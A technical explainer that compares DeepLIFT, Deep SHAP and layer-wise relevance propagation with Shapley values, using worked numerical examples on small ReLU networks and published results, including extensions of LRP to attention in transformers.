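Using DeepLIFT to approximate Shapley values is appealing because it is fast. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features, so adding them one at a time in even a single order takes 10,000 runs of the network (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017, *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*).

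### Differences, multipliers and the chain rule

A network can compute the earlier model, which outputs 1 if at least one of two yes-or-no features is on, as 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2), where ReLU(t) is t if t is positive and 0 otherwise. When both features are on, the ReLU's input is −1 and its output is 0. A small change to either feature doesn't change the network's output, so both derivatives are zero, even though turning on the two features together raised the output from 0 to 1.

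DeepLIFT avoids this problem by working with differences from a reference:

1. Run the network on the reference and on the input, and record every neuron's activation both times. For a neuron t, Δt is the second activation minus the first.
2. Divide each neuron's Δt among the neurons that feed it. The parts must add up to Δt, a requirement that Shrikumar and colleagues call summation-to-delta.
3. Turn each part into a multiplier. If neuron x receives the part C of Δt, its multiplier is m(x→t) = C / Δx, the contribution per unit of difference.
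4. Combine the multipliers backwards through the network with a chain rule, m(x→z) = Σ m(x→y) × m(y→z), where the sum runs over the neurons y between x and z.
5. Multiply each input feature's multiplier for the output by the feature's own difference from the reference. The result is its score.

The chain rule preserves the totals from step 2, so the scores add up to f(x) − f(r), where r is the reference. DeepLIFT therefore has local accuracy.

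Step 2 needs a rule for each kind of neuron. For a weighted sum y = b + Σ w x, the difference is Δy = Σ w Δx, so each input gets w Δx and its multiplier is its weight. The constant b cancels and receives no score. An activation function such as a ReLU has only one input, so the Rescale rule gives that input the whole difference, with multiplier Δy / Δx.

In the example with a reference of (0, 0), the ReLU's input falls from 1 to −1 and its output falls from 1 to 0, so its multiplier is 1/2. The weights into and out of the ReLU are all −1, so each feature's multiplier is also 1/2. Both features score 1/2, which equals their Shapley value.

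DeepLIFT users choose which neuron to treat as the output. Shrikumar and colleagues recommend the input to a final sigmoid, a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose the sigmoid's input is x1 + x2, with a reference of 0 for both. If the sigmoid's output is explained instead, x1 gets a score of 0.5 at (100, 0). At (100, 100), the output is practically unchanged and x1 gets only 0.25, though it adds 100 to the sigmoid's input in both cases. Scoring contributions to the sigmoid's input avoids this, but it explains a different function from the one that produces the probability.

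### Rescale and RevealCancel

The Rescale rule gives a less satisfying result for the minimum of two numbers, which a network can compute as min(a, b) = a − ReLU(a − b). At (10, 6) with a reference of (0, 0), the ReLU's input and output are both 4, so its multiplier is 1. Then a contributes 10 directly and −10 through the ReLU, for a score of 0, while b contributes 6 through the ReLU. Rescale therefore gives scores of (0, 6) at this input, and (5, 0) at (5, 6).

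Shrikumar and colleagues call this misleading because both numbers matter to the minimum. The Shapley values reflect that by giving each number 3 of the 6, since the minimum is 0 unless both are present.

Their second rule, RevealCancel, separates the inputs that push a neuron up from those that push it down. Let s be the activation function's input on the reference, P the sum of the positive changes to that input, and N the sum of the negative ones. For an activation function f, the rule assigns

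Δy⁺ = ½ [f(s + P) − f(s)] + ½ [f(s + N + P) − f(s + N)]

Δy⁻ = ½ [f(s + N) − f(s)] + ½ [f(s + P + N) − f(s + P)]

to the two groups. These are the Shapley values of a game with two players, P and N. Each group then has its own multiplier, Δy⁺/P or Δy⁻/N.

For the minimum, s = 0, P = 10 and N = −6. The positive group gets ½ × 10 + ½ × 4 = 7, and the negative group gets ½ × 0 + ½ × (4 − 10) = −3. Since the network subtracts the ReLU's output from a, the final scores are 10 − 7 = 3 for a and 0 − (−3) = 3 for b, the same as the Shapley values.

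Rescale's answer can be defended, however, because Integrated Gradients also gives the whole minimum to the smaller number. Sundararajan and colleagues consider it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either that result or the equal split. Integrated Gradients is also linked to game theory through the Aumann–Shapley value, which extends the Shapley value to players who can join in tiny steps.

RevealCancel can also be too sensitive. Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(t − 5) and its inputs contribute 6 and −4 to t, so t is 2 and the output stays at 0. Rescale gives both inputs 0. RevealCancel and Shapley values both give them ½ and −½, because the first input alone would have activated the neuron. If a sum below 5 is only noise, Rescale's zeros are more useful.

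When Shrikumar and colleagues explained a network trained on simulated DNA sequences, they got the least noise by using Rescale in the convolutional layers, which detect short patterns, and RevealCancel in the fully connected layer. According to *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje, 2018), this combination later became the software's default. DeepLIFT's developers therefore chose to move away from Shapley values in some layers.

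### Two networks for one function

DeepLIFT can also give different scores to the same function. Consider two networks:

- Network A computes ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2)).
- Network B computes ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2)).

The terms ReLU(x1) − 1 and ReLU(x1 − 1) differ only when x1 is below 1, and then both networks output 0. The networks therefore have the same output for every input. Both output 1 at (3, 1) and 0 at the reference (0, 0).

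In network A, the outer ReLU's input rises from −1 to 1 while its output rises from 0 to 1, so Rescale gives it a multiplier of 1/2. The scores are 3 × 1/2 = 1.5 and −1 × 1/2 = −0.5. In network B, the inner ReLU's input rises from −1 to 2 while its output rises from 0 to 2, so its multiplier is 2/3. The outer ReLU has a multiplier of 1, so the scores are 3 × 2/3 = 2 and −1.

Shapley values depend only on the function a network computes, so they are the same for both networks. The output is 2 with x1 alone, 0 with x2 alone or neither input, and 1 with both, so the Shapley value is 1.5 for x1 and −0.5 for x2.

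Both lists of scores add up to 1, the output. They give the explanation models 1.5z'1 − 0.5z'2 and 2z'1 − z'2, which both fit Definition 1 and satisfy local accuracy, so the additive form does not distinguish between them. Together, however, the scores violate consistency. The two networks have the same marginal contributions, so consistency requires equal scores, but x1 gets 1.5 in one network and 2 in the other.

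This example, including its input and reference, is from Appendix B of Sundararajan et al. They introduced implementation invariance, the requirement that networks computing the same function get the same scores, and used the example to show that DeepLIFT violates it. Integrated Gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks.

Their example uses the 2016 version of DeepLIFT, which had no RevealCancel rule. RevealCancel would give 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks. But it fails on the same networks if the input is (3, 0) and the reference is (0, 1). Both features then increase the outer ReLU's input, so RevealCancel has only one group and reduces to Rescale.

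| Input | Reference | Rule | Network A | Network B | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | (0, 0) | Rescale | 1.5, −0.5 | 2, −1 | 1.5, −0.5 |
| (3, 1) | (0, 0) | RevealCancel | 1.5, −0.5 | 1.5, −0.5 | 1.5, −0.5 |
| (3, 0) | (0, 1) | Either | 1.5, 0.5 | 1.33, 0.67 | 1.5, 0.5 |

Sundararajan and colleagues' explanation is that the chain rule holds for derivatives but not for ratios of finite differences. But the two sides of their equation are equal, because it has a single quantity at each stage and the middle difference cancels. The problem arises when several inputs meet at one neuron and share its multiplier. Network A subtracts 1 where x1 and x2 meet, which reduces both features' scores, while network B subtracts 1 on x1's own path, which reduces only x1's score.

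DeepLIFT's scores thus depend on the network used to compute a function, whereas the uniqueness theorem concerns only the function itself. When DeepLIFT returns the Shapley values, as it does for network A, the match is partly due to how the function was written as a network.

Sundararajan and colleagues object that training can end at either of two equivalent sets of weights, depending on the starting point, and that this should not change the explanation. Shrikumar and colleagues accepted in 2018 that DeepLIFT could give "slightly different results" for equivalent networks. In the example above, x1's score is a third higher in network B than in network A. One could also argue that two networks which compute the same output in different ways should have different explanations. In that case Shapley values are the wrong target, because they are always the same for both networks.

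### When DeepLIFT and the Shapley value agree

In the SHAP paper, Lundberg and Lee claim that DeepLIFT approximates Shapley values, assuming that "the input features are independent of one another and the deep model ...". They also take the average input as the reference.

Under these conditions DeepLIFT gives exact Shapley values. In a linear model, a feature's marginal contribution is its weight times its difference from the reference, whatever order the features are added in, and both DeepLIFT rules return this value. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values Approximation* (Ancona, Öztireli and Gross, 2019) proves that occlusion, Integrated Gradients and the product of gradient and input also give exact Shapley values for linear models when the reference is zero. Agreement on linear models therefore does little to distinguish DeepLIFT from these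 methods, and such models can be explained without DeepLIFT.

If a model is nonlinear, a single average input cannot replace the whole background. Suppose a model computes ReLU(x), where x is −1 half the time and 1 half the time. At x = 1, DeepLIFT with the mean of 0 as its reference gives a score of 1 − 0 = 1. The model's average output is ½, so the SHAP value is 1 − ½ = ½. With only one feature, there is no credit to divide, so the error comes from replacing the background with its mean.

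With a single fixed reference, DeepLIFT also gives exact Shapley values for a nonlinear network if each ReLU stays on or stays off across all coalitions, because the network then follows the same linear formula on all of them.

The rules can also be exact at a single neuron. *Explaining a series of models by propagating Shapley values* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2022) describes both rules as versions of one procedure, which sorts a neuron's inputs into groups, computes the exact Shapley value of each group, and divides it among the group's inputs in proportion to their contributions. Rescale uses one group. RevealCancel uses two, one for inputs that push the neuron up and one for inputs that push it down, so it is exact when each group has at most one input, as in the min example.

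When two inputs have contributions of the same sign, both rules can be wrong. For ReLU(a + b − 1) at (1, 3) with a reference of (0, 0), they assign the whole output of 3 to the single group and divide it in the ratio 1 to 3, giving scores of 0.75 and 2.25. The Shapley values are 0.5 and 2.5, because a has no effect on its own. More groups would reduce such errors, but the computation required grows exponentially with the number of groups.

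### How the DeepLIFT and SHAP papers influenced each other

DeepLIFT did not begin as a way to estimate Shapley values. *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016), the first preprint on the method, does not mention them. It gives one rule for computing multipliers for activation functions, later called the Rescale rule, and does not separate positive from negative changes.

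The preprint's rules for other kinds of neuron follow no common principle. For a product of two neurons, the multiplier for x1 is x2's reference value plus half of Δx2, which gives exactly the Shapley value. For a neuron that outputs the largest of its inputs, the largest input gets all the credit. In the quiz where Adam got 5 questions right, Ben 4 and Carl 0, this rule gives Adam all $5, whereas the Shapley values are $3, $2 and $0. For a neuron that outputs the largest of several linear functions, the rule averages the slopes along the straight line from the reference to the input, as Integrated Gradients does.

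In their workshop paper later in 2016, Lundberg and Lee called DeepLIFT's choices "intuitive, but arbitrary". They proposed using the Shapley values of each component instead, and gave a neuron that outputs its largest input as an example where this would change the attributions.

Shrikumar and colleagues then introduced RevealCancel in the 2017 DeepLIFT paper. In the section heading, they call it an improved approximation of the Shapley values, and they cite the workshop paper for the connection. They point out that Lundberg and Lee had worked from the preprint, which did not treat positive and negative changes separately. The order of events suggests that the Shapley interpretation helped shape the new rule, but the reason Shrikumar and colleagues give for it is the failure on min(a, b).

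In the SHAP paper, Lundberg and Lee make the stronger claim that their insights improve DeepLIFT and that the new version includes updates to better match Shapley values. They compare the old and new versions by masking pixels of handwritten digits, and in the acknowledgments they thank Shrikumar for feedback. By then they had also softened their criticism of the original rules from "arbitrary" to "heuristically chosen".

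### Deep SHAP

The SHAP paper also proposes a method of its own, Deep SHAP, that puts the workshop paper's idea into practice:

1. Split the network into components with easily computed Shapley values: linear layers, activation functions with one input, and max pooling, which outputs the largest of several values.
2. Compute each component's Shapley values, with missing inputs set to their expected values.
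3. Divide each Shapley value by the input's difference from its expected value to get a multiplier.
4. Combine the multipliers with DeepLIFT's chain rule.

For a linear layer, the multiplier is the weight. For an activation function it is Δy / Δx, because the only input receives the whole difference in output. Deep SHAP's rules therefore match the Linear and Rescale rules everywhere except at max pooling, where Deep SHAP would split the quiz prize 3, 2 and 0. Deep SHAP also lacks implementation invariance, because it still gives (0, 6) for min(a, b) if the network builds the minimum from a ReLU, but (3, 3) if the network computes −max(−a, −b) with a pooling neuron.

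Exact Shapley values for every component do not guarantee exact values for the whole network. Ancona and colleagues point out that the chain rule does not hold in general for Shapley values. Suppose a network outputs the larger of a + b and 2b, with a = 3, b = 2 and a reference of (0, 0). The two sums are 5 and 4, and their Shapley values for the maximum are 3 and 2, so their multipliers are 3/5 and 1/2. The chain rule then gives 3/5 × 3 = 1.8 for a and 3/5 × 2 + 1/2 × 4 = 3.2 for b. For the whole network, a alone gives 3, b alone gives 4 and both give 5, so the true Shapley values are 2 and 3. The values for each component are exact, but the chained results are off by 0.2 because a and b both feed the first sum and b also feeds the second.

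Researchers disagree about what Deep SHAP is. Ancona and colleagues leave it out of their experiments because they consider it equivalent to Rescale with a fixed reference of zero, although under the SHAP paper's description this is true only for networks without max pooling. Chen and colleagues, two of whom wrote the SHAP paper, write that the original introduction was so brief and informal that it is hard to know exactly what the method does. They define it as Rescale with the average input as the reference.

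They also argue that the average input is the wrong reference for a nonlinear model, because background Shapley values equal the average of the scores for many single references, not the scores for one average reference. In the ReLU(x) example, the references −1 and 1 give scores of 1 and 0, which average to the correct ½. The newer version, Generalized DeepSHAP, averages scores this way, and Chen and colleagues found that 1,000 references gave stable scores. Shrikumar and colleagues had already suggested averaging over several references, such as shuffled copies of a DNA sequence.

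Averaging over many references visibly changes the scores. Chen and colleagues explained an image classifier's output for pictures of black objects, such as an ostrich. Dark pixels got little credit with an all-black reference and much more with 1,000 random training images as references. Chen and colleagues describe the first result as biased, but it is not an error in DeepLIFT's approximation. Replacing a black pixel with a black one changes nothing, so its exact Shapley value for that reference is also zero. They found the same effect with Shapley sampling, which estimates the exact values without bias. The new references changed the value function, which is a separate matter from how well DeepLIFT approximates the Shapley values of a given value function.

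### Measured errors

Ancona and colleagues tested how closely DeepLIFT approximates Shapley values on three networks, replacing missing features with zero. They measured the size of the errors and checked whether DeepLIFT's scores put the features in the same order as the Shapley values.

| Task | Features | Inputs explained | Source of the Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity of Parkinson's disease | 18 | 100 | Exact, from 262,144 network runs per input |
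| Patterns in DNA | 200 | 50 | Sampling, about 800,000 iterations per input |
| Handwritten digits | 784 | 50 | Sampling until convergence, about 4 hours |

On all three tasks, both DeepLIFT rules were less accurate than Ancona and colleagues' own method, Deep Approximate Shapley Propagation (DASP). DASP treats a random coalition of a given size as a normal distribution and passes its mean and variance through the network. The gap was large for the digits. Ancona and colleagues conclude that backpropagation methods are fast but coarse approximations. The comparison favours DASP in one respect, because DASP runs the network several times for each feature, while DeepLIFT makes one backward pass.

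On the DNA task, the most accurate backward method used Rescale in the convolutional layers and RevealCancel in the dense layer. RevealCancel is closer to the Shapley value at each neuron, but using it in every layer did not give the most accurate final scores. Errors at different neurons can cancel or compound as they propagate back to the input.

Other evidence suggests that Rescale is closer to Integrated Gradients than to the Shapley value. Shrikumar and colleagues cite an earlier study led by Ancona that found a very high correlation between Rescale and Integrated Gradients. In their own 2018 test, Shrikumar and colleagues scored the neurons inside a digit classifier. They reset the 10 per cent of neurons that differed most from the reference to their reference values, and compared the change in output with the sum of those neurons' scores. The table shows the mean absolute error.

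| Method | First convolutional layer | Second convolutional layer |
|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT, default mixture | 422 | 146 |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale only | 454 | 255 |
| Integrated Gradients, 10 steps | 458 | 256 |

DeepLIFT's default took about 15 seconds and Integrated Gradients about 564. This test measures how well an additive explanation model predicts the output for one coalition, not its distance from the Shapley values. Rescale and Integrated Gradients made errors of nearly the same size, and adding RevealCancel reduced the error a great deal in the second layer.

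In later work from the SHAP group, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that Generalized DeepSHAP is biased and accept the bias in exchange for speed. They recommend the method for debugging and for finding scientific leads to study further. For high-stakes decisions, they suggest letting a method with guarantees run to completion or using a model that people can interpret directly.

*Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) likewise classes DeepLIFT and Deep SHAP as biased estimators and DASP as a less biased one. It also describes Shapley Explanation Networks, which instead restrict the design of the network to make its Shapley values easier to compute. The values are exact when the network has a single hidden layer of this kind, but the method cannot explain an ordinary network that is already trained.

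## Is layer-wise relevance propagation a form of DeepLIFT?

The SHAP paper's case for including LRP rests on one of its four sentences about the method, which states that LRP "is equivalent to DeepLIFT with the reference activations of all neurons fixed to zero". Lundberg and Lee credit this observation to Shrikumar and colleagues, and infer from it that a missing input takes the value 0 and that LRP fits Definition 1. The equivalence holds for one LRP rule, in networks whose neurons have no bias (a constant added to the weighted sum) and whose activation functions output zero when their input is zero.

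### Conservation

Bach and colleagues start from a classifier whose output f(x) is positive if it detects something, such as a cat, and negative if it does not. The output neuron's relevance is f(x). Working backwards, each neuron j divides its relevance R_j into messages R(i←j) to the neurons i that feed it, under two constraints:

- The messages that a neuron sends add up to its relevance.
- A neuron's relevance is the sum of the messages it receives.

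The total is therefore the same in every layer, and the scores of the input features add up to f(x).

Conservation fixes the sum of the relevance scores but not how it is divided among the features. Bach and colleagues give a counterexample that divides a linear classifier's output in proportion to the absolute size of each feature's term. For x1 − x2 at (3, 1), this gives scores of 1.5 and 0.5, although x2 lowers the output. In *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015) add two more for images, one that gives every pixel an equal share and one that gives everything to the first pixel.

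LRP has no reference input. Bach and colleagues want contributions measured relative to the point where the classifier is undecided, which is an output of 0, so the offset in the additive form is 0. SHAP's local accuracy uses the output for the empty coalition, a blank input, as the offset. The two offsets match only if that output is 0.

### The rules

Write a_i for the activation of neuron i, w_ij for its weight into neuron j, and z_ij = a_i w_ij for its contribution. The total input to neuron j is z_j = Σ z_ij + b_j, where b_j is the bias. Bach and colleagues' basic rule divides relevance in proportion to the contributions:

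R(i←j) = (z_ij / z_j) × R_j

If z_j is close to zero, the messages can become enormous. The ε rule prevents this by moving the denominator away from zero:

R(i←j) = z_ij / (z_j + ε × sign(z_j)) × R_j

The αβ rule treats positive and negative contributions separately, with α + β = 1:

R(i←j) = (α z_ij⁺ / z_j⁺ + β z_ij⁻ / z_j⁻) × R_j

Here z_ij⁺ and z_ij⁻ are the positive and negative parts of a contribution, and z_j⁺ and z_j⁻ are their totals, including the bias. With α = 1 and β = 0, only positive contributions count. Montavon and colleagues call this the z+ rule but leave out the bias.

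A single neuron that computes ReLU(x1 − x2) shows how much the rules differ. At (3, 1) it outputs 2.

| Rule | x1 | x2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| ε rule, ε = 1 | 2 | −0.67 | 1.33 |
| αβ rule, α = 2, β = −1 | 4 | −2 | 2 |
| αβ rule, α = β = ½ | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| z+ rule | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Shapley values, zero reference | 2.5 | −0.5 | 2 |

The ε rule loses a third of the relevance here, and Bach and colleagues note that a very large ε absorbs all of it. The setting α = β = ½, which they use to illustrate conservation, gives x2 a positive score even though x2 lowers the output. None of the rules returns the Shapley values.

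### From "similar results" to "equivalent"

In their 2016 preprint, Shrikumar and colleagues make a more cautious claim than the SHAP paper. They write that DeepLIFT and LRP "give similar results" if all reference activations are zero, which happens when all biases and all reference inputs are zero. They add that biases are often not zero in practice, and that this is why DeepLIFT works better. The SHAP paper keeps the condition that reference activations are zero but omits the remark about biases.

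Their proof concerns a different equivalence, between LRP and gradient × input, which multiplies each input by the output's derivative with respect to it. For a network of ReLUs it runs as follows:

1. Use the basic rule with the bias in the denominator. For an active ReLU, z_j equals the activation a_j, so neuron i receives a_i w_ij R_j / a_j.
2. Start with the output neuron k, whose relevance is its own activation a_k. The a_k cancels, and each neuron j below it receives a_j w_jk.
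3. Go back one more layer. Neuron i receives the sum of a_i w_ij × a_j w_jk / a_j over all j. Each a_j cancels, which leaves a_i × Σ w_ij w_jk.
4. That sum is the derivative of the output with respect to a_i. An inactive ReLU fits the pattern too, because it receives no relevance and its derivative is zero.

Shrikumar and colleagues state the result for all piecewise linear activations, which is slightly too broad. The cancellation requires an activation whose slope equals its output divided by its input, as a ReLU's does. This fails for an activation that equals its input between 0 and 1 and stays at 1 above that. If the input is 2, the basic rule passes back a relevance of 1, but the derivative is 0.

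Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) prove in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* that the ε rule, with ε small enough to ignore, always equals the input times a modified gradient, in which the ratio f(z)/z replaces the derivative of each activation function f. DeepLIFT's Rescale rule uses (f(z) − f(z̄)) / (z − z̄) instead, where z̄ is the neuron's input on the reference. The two ratios are the same if z̄ and f(0) are both zero. A reference of zero gives z̄ = 0 at every neuron if the network has no biases and f(0) = 0 throughout.

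ReLU and tanh meet the condition on f, but the sigmoid does not, because it equals ½ at zero. For an input of 0.01, the sigmoid's LRP ratio is about 50, while its DeepLIFT ratio is about 0.25, which is also the sigmoid's slope there. In tests on handwritten digits, Ancona and colleagues found that the ε rule failed with sigmoid and softplus activations. They suggest that such large ratios concentrate the scores on a few features.

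The equivalence does not cover DeepLIFT's other rule, RevealCancel, which gives the Shapley values of 2.5 and −0.5 for ReLU(x1 − x2). It also does not make LRP's scores Shapley values. The earlier network for the minimum of two numbers has no biases, so LRP's basic rule gives it the same scores as Rescale, and those scores differ from the Shapley values.

### What a bias does

Networks A and B from the DeepLIFT example are ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2)) and ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2)). Each contains a bias of −1, and both output 1 at (3, 1).

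In network A, the outer neuron receives 3 from x1, −1 from x2 and −1 from the bias. Under the basic rule, these numbers are also the relevance messages, so x1 scores 3, x2 scores −1 and the bias keeps −1. In network B, the outer neuron sends relevance of 2 to the inner neuron and −1 to x2. The inner neuron receives 3 from x1 and −1 from its bias, so its relevance of 2 splits into 3 for x1 and −1 for the bias. In both networks, the inputs score (3, −1), which adds up to 2 although the output is 1.

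Bach and colleagues derive the size of this leak. The messages to a neuron's inputs add up to R_j × (1 − b_j / z_j), which is 1 × (1 + 1) = 2 for network A's outer neuron. They note that one can redistribute the bias's relevance over the inputs if necessary. Leaving the bias out of the denominator spreads its share in proportion to the contributions. In network A, this splits the relevance of 1 in the ratio 3 to −1, giving 1.5 and −0.5. In network B, x1 is the inner neuron's only input, so it gets all of that neuron's relevance of 2. Another way is to divide the bias equally among the inputs, as Bach and colleagues do for a linear classifier.

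| Treatment of the bias | Network A | Network B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| It keeps its share | 3, −1 | 3, −1 | 2 |
| Spread in proportion | 1.5, −0.5 | 2, −1 | 1 |
| Spread equally | 2.5, −1.5 | 2, −1 | 1 |
| z+ rule, bias ignored | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| Shapley values, zero reference | 1.5, −0.5 | 1.5, −0.5 | 1 |

Sundararajan and colleagues used these networks to argue against LRP as well as DeepLIFT. For LRP, whether implementation invariance fails here depends on how the bias is treated. If the bias keeps its share, the scores are gradient × input, which depends only on the function, so the networks get the same scores, but the scores add up to the wrong total. Spreading the bias's share corrects the total but makes the scores depend on how the network computes the function.

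The proportional scores are the same as DeepLIFT's Rescale scores with a reference of (0, 0), even though the networks have biases. When the input is zero and no bias is positive, every ReLU outputs 0, so all the reference activations are zero. Rescale also leaves the bias out of its denominator. For ReLU networks, Lundberg and Lee's claim therefore also holds in a case that Ancona and colleagues' conditions don't cover, as long as LRP spreads its biases in proportion.

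This version also fails when biases are positive. For ReLU(x + 1) at x = 1, the output is 2, and LRP that spreads the bias over the inputs gives x a score of 2. DeepLIFT with a reference of 0 gives x a score of 1, because the neuron outputs 1 at the reference. Setting that reference activation to zero by hand, as Lundberg and Lee's wording suggests, would not change the model's output of 1 at x = 0, so the explanation would no longer match a mapping function that replaces missing inputs with zeros.

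A bias can also receive all the relevance. In the earlier network 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2), the ReLU is inactive at (1, 1), so the output comes entirely from the bias of 1. If that relevance stays with the bias, both features score 0, whereas DeepLIFT gives them ½ each.

### Only positive evidence

The z+ rule gives (1, 0) for both networks, so x2 gets a relevance of 0 even though it lowers the output from 2 to 1. The Shapley value of x2 is −0.5. Adjusting the bias could not make the z+ rule return a negative number there, because when the output and all the activations are non-negative, each message is a non-negative share of a non-negative relevance.

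The z+ rule can also assign relevance to a feature that has no effect. For non-negative inputs, ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x2) equals x1, so x2 doesn't affect the output. At (3, 1) the output is 4 − 1 = 3. The rule assigns all of this relevance to the first ReLU, the only one that contributes positively, and then divides it between x1 and x2 in the ratio 3 to 1, which gives scores of 2.25 and 0.75. A network that outputs x1 directly computes the same function on these inputs but would give scores of 3 and 0, so the rule lacks implementation invariance and therefore SHAP's consistency.

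Montavon and colleagues consider it desirable for a heatmap to have no negative scores, a property they call positivity. They call a heatmap "consistent" if it is positive and conserves relevance, which is unrelated to consistency in the SHAP paper. They acknowledge that positivity assumes the model finds no contradictory evidence in the input. Ancona and colleagues found that this assumption fails on their tasks, where removing the pixels with negative scores increased the output.

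A more serious problem is that some LRP rules partly ignore the later layers of deep networks, an earlier result that Sixt and Landgraf (2022) summarize in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*. These rules in effect pass relevance back through each layer by multiplying it by a matrix with no negative entries. The product of many such matrices quickly approaches one that turns every starting point into a multiple of the same heatmap. Rescaling the heatmap for display removes the multiple, so the picture stays the same if one explains a different class or randomizes the last layer.

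The earlier result is from *When Explanations Lie*, which tested several methods that replace the gradient with a custom score in the backward pass. Only DeepLIFT passed. Some of the most used LRP rules therefore behave differently on this test from DeepLIFT, which Lundberg and Lee equate with LRP.

### The justification by Taylor expansion

Bach and colleagues motivate their rules by conservation and by how plausible the results look. Montavon and colleagues, who include most of the same people, admit that the choice among the rules "was mainly heuristic and lacked a strong theoretical justification". They developed deep Taylor decomposition to provide that justification.

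The idea starts from a root point, an input close to x at which the function is zero. A first-order Taylor expansion around the root point scores each feature by multiplying the function's slope there by the difference between the feature's value in x and its value at the root point. Finding a good root point for a whole network is hard, so Montavon and colleagues find one for each neuron and pass the resulting scores back through the network. The propagation rule they get depends on where they look for the root point.

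The neuron ReLU(x1 − x2) at (3, 1) has a root point wherever x1 = x2, and its slopes are 1 and −1:

- The origin, (0, 0), gives 3 and −1, as the basic rule does.
- The nearest root point, (2, 2), gives 1 and 1. This is the w² rule, which divides relevance in proportion to the squared weights.
- If one lowers only the inputs with positive weights, the root point is (1, 1). It gives 2 and 0, the z+ rule's scores.
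- The point (½, ½) gives 2.5 and −0.5, the Shapley values.

A root point plays the same role as DeepLIFT's reference, except that each neuron has its own and it can move with the input. Any root point (t, t) gives the scores 3 − t and t − 1, so a suitable t produces any pair that adds up to 2. Sixt and Landgraf prove more generally that deep Taylor decomposition can justify any explanation if the root points change with the input. If the root points stay constant near the input, the decomposition takes a form similar to gradient × input.

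They also object that a Taylor expansion of a ReLU network is valid only if the root point and the input lie in the same linear region. The practical version of the method does not enforce this, and in a small network they found many root points outside the region. They contrast deep Taylor decomposition with Shapley values, which have a set of axioms that uniquely determines them, whereas no comparable result exists for deep Taylor decomposition.

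Montavon and colleagues' experiment supports a narrower claim, that their rules conserve relevance. They trained a network with one hidden layer to output 100 if a picture of two digits contained a digit from 0 to 3, and 0 otherwise. Two deep Taylor rules produced pixel scores that were never negative and added up to the output. Taylor expansion of the whole network around its nearest root point produced scores that added up to much less. The experiment does not test networks with positive biases, because Montavon and colleagues kept every bias at or below zero during training to guarantee that each neuron had a root point.

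### One name for many rules

Practitioners usually combine the rules. A study of tissue images, *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, used the ε rule in the fully connected layer and the αβ rule in the convolutional layers. It set ε to 1, which may be too large for the proofs that ignore ε to apply. *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP* (2019) checks how well the scores locate objects in photographs to test whether such mixtures improve on earlier uses of LRP. Other researchers have used the αβ rule with α = 1 and β = 0 to look for signs of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans.

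Lundberg and Lee's equivalence covers none of these uses in full, because it concerns only one member of the family.

### Products and attention

All of these rules assume that a neuron adds up its inputs. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, also multiply quantities that both depend on the input. An attention layer multiplies a vector of values for each word by a weight that determines how much the layer draws from that word. To compute the weights, the layer multiplies vectors called queries and keys, then applies a softmax, which turns the results into positive numbers that add up to 1.

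Researchers have extended LRP to attention in two main ways. CP-LRP (2022) treats the attention weights as constants and sends all relevance to the values. *AttnLRP* (2024) splits relevance equally between the weights and the values, then passes the weights' half back through the softmax with a Taylor expansion. Its derivation uses deep Taylor decomposition, so Sixt and Landgraf's objections to that theory are relevant to it too.

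You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, show that equal splitting breaks implementation invariance. Their example is x1 × x2 × x3 at (2, 3, 4), where the output is 24:

| Method | x1 | x2 | x3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal splitting, (x1 × x2) × x3 | 6 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| Equal splitting, x1 × (x2 × x3) | 12 | 6 | 6 | 24 |
| Leave-one-out | 24 | 24 | 24 | 72 |
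| Shapley values, zero reference | 8 | 8 | 8 | 24 |

If x1 and x2 are multiplied first, they share half of the relevance and x3 gets the other half. DeepLIFT's 2016 rule for products gives the same scores if the reference values are zero. In that case, both methods have the flaw that their scores depend on the order of multiplication.

To test the effect in a trained model, You and colleagues built two attention networks without a softmax that had identical weights and differed only in the order of multiplication. The networks classified small images of handwritten digits with 85 per cent accuracy. Although they compute the same function, the correlation between their AttnLRP scores was 0.79. The correlation with leave-one-out scores, computed by setting one pixel at a time to zero, was 0.07 for one network and −0.07 for the other.

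They then trained BERT, a language model, to classify texts from two standard datasets and compared the methods on it. They measured the correlation with leave-one-out and how the output changes as words are removed in order of their scores. The last column shows the gap between the results of removing the least relevant words first and removing the most relevant first, and a larger gap is better.

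| Dataset | Method | Correlation with leave-one-out | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST | Integrated Gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 |
| SST | AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 |
| SST | CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| IMDB | Integrated Gradients | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| IMDB | AttnLRP | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| IMDB | CP-LRP | 0.26 | 6.75 |

You et al. conclude that passing relevance through the softmax is a major source of error, especially in the middle and later layers. The evidence is strongest on SST, where CP-LRP's correlation is more than twice AttnLRP's, although AttnLRP has a slightly larger gap there. On IMDB the correlations are almost equal. Leave-one-out is also a questionable standard for methods that divide up an output, since its own scores add up to three times the output in the product example.

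### LRP in current language models

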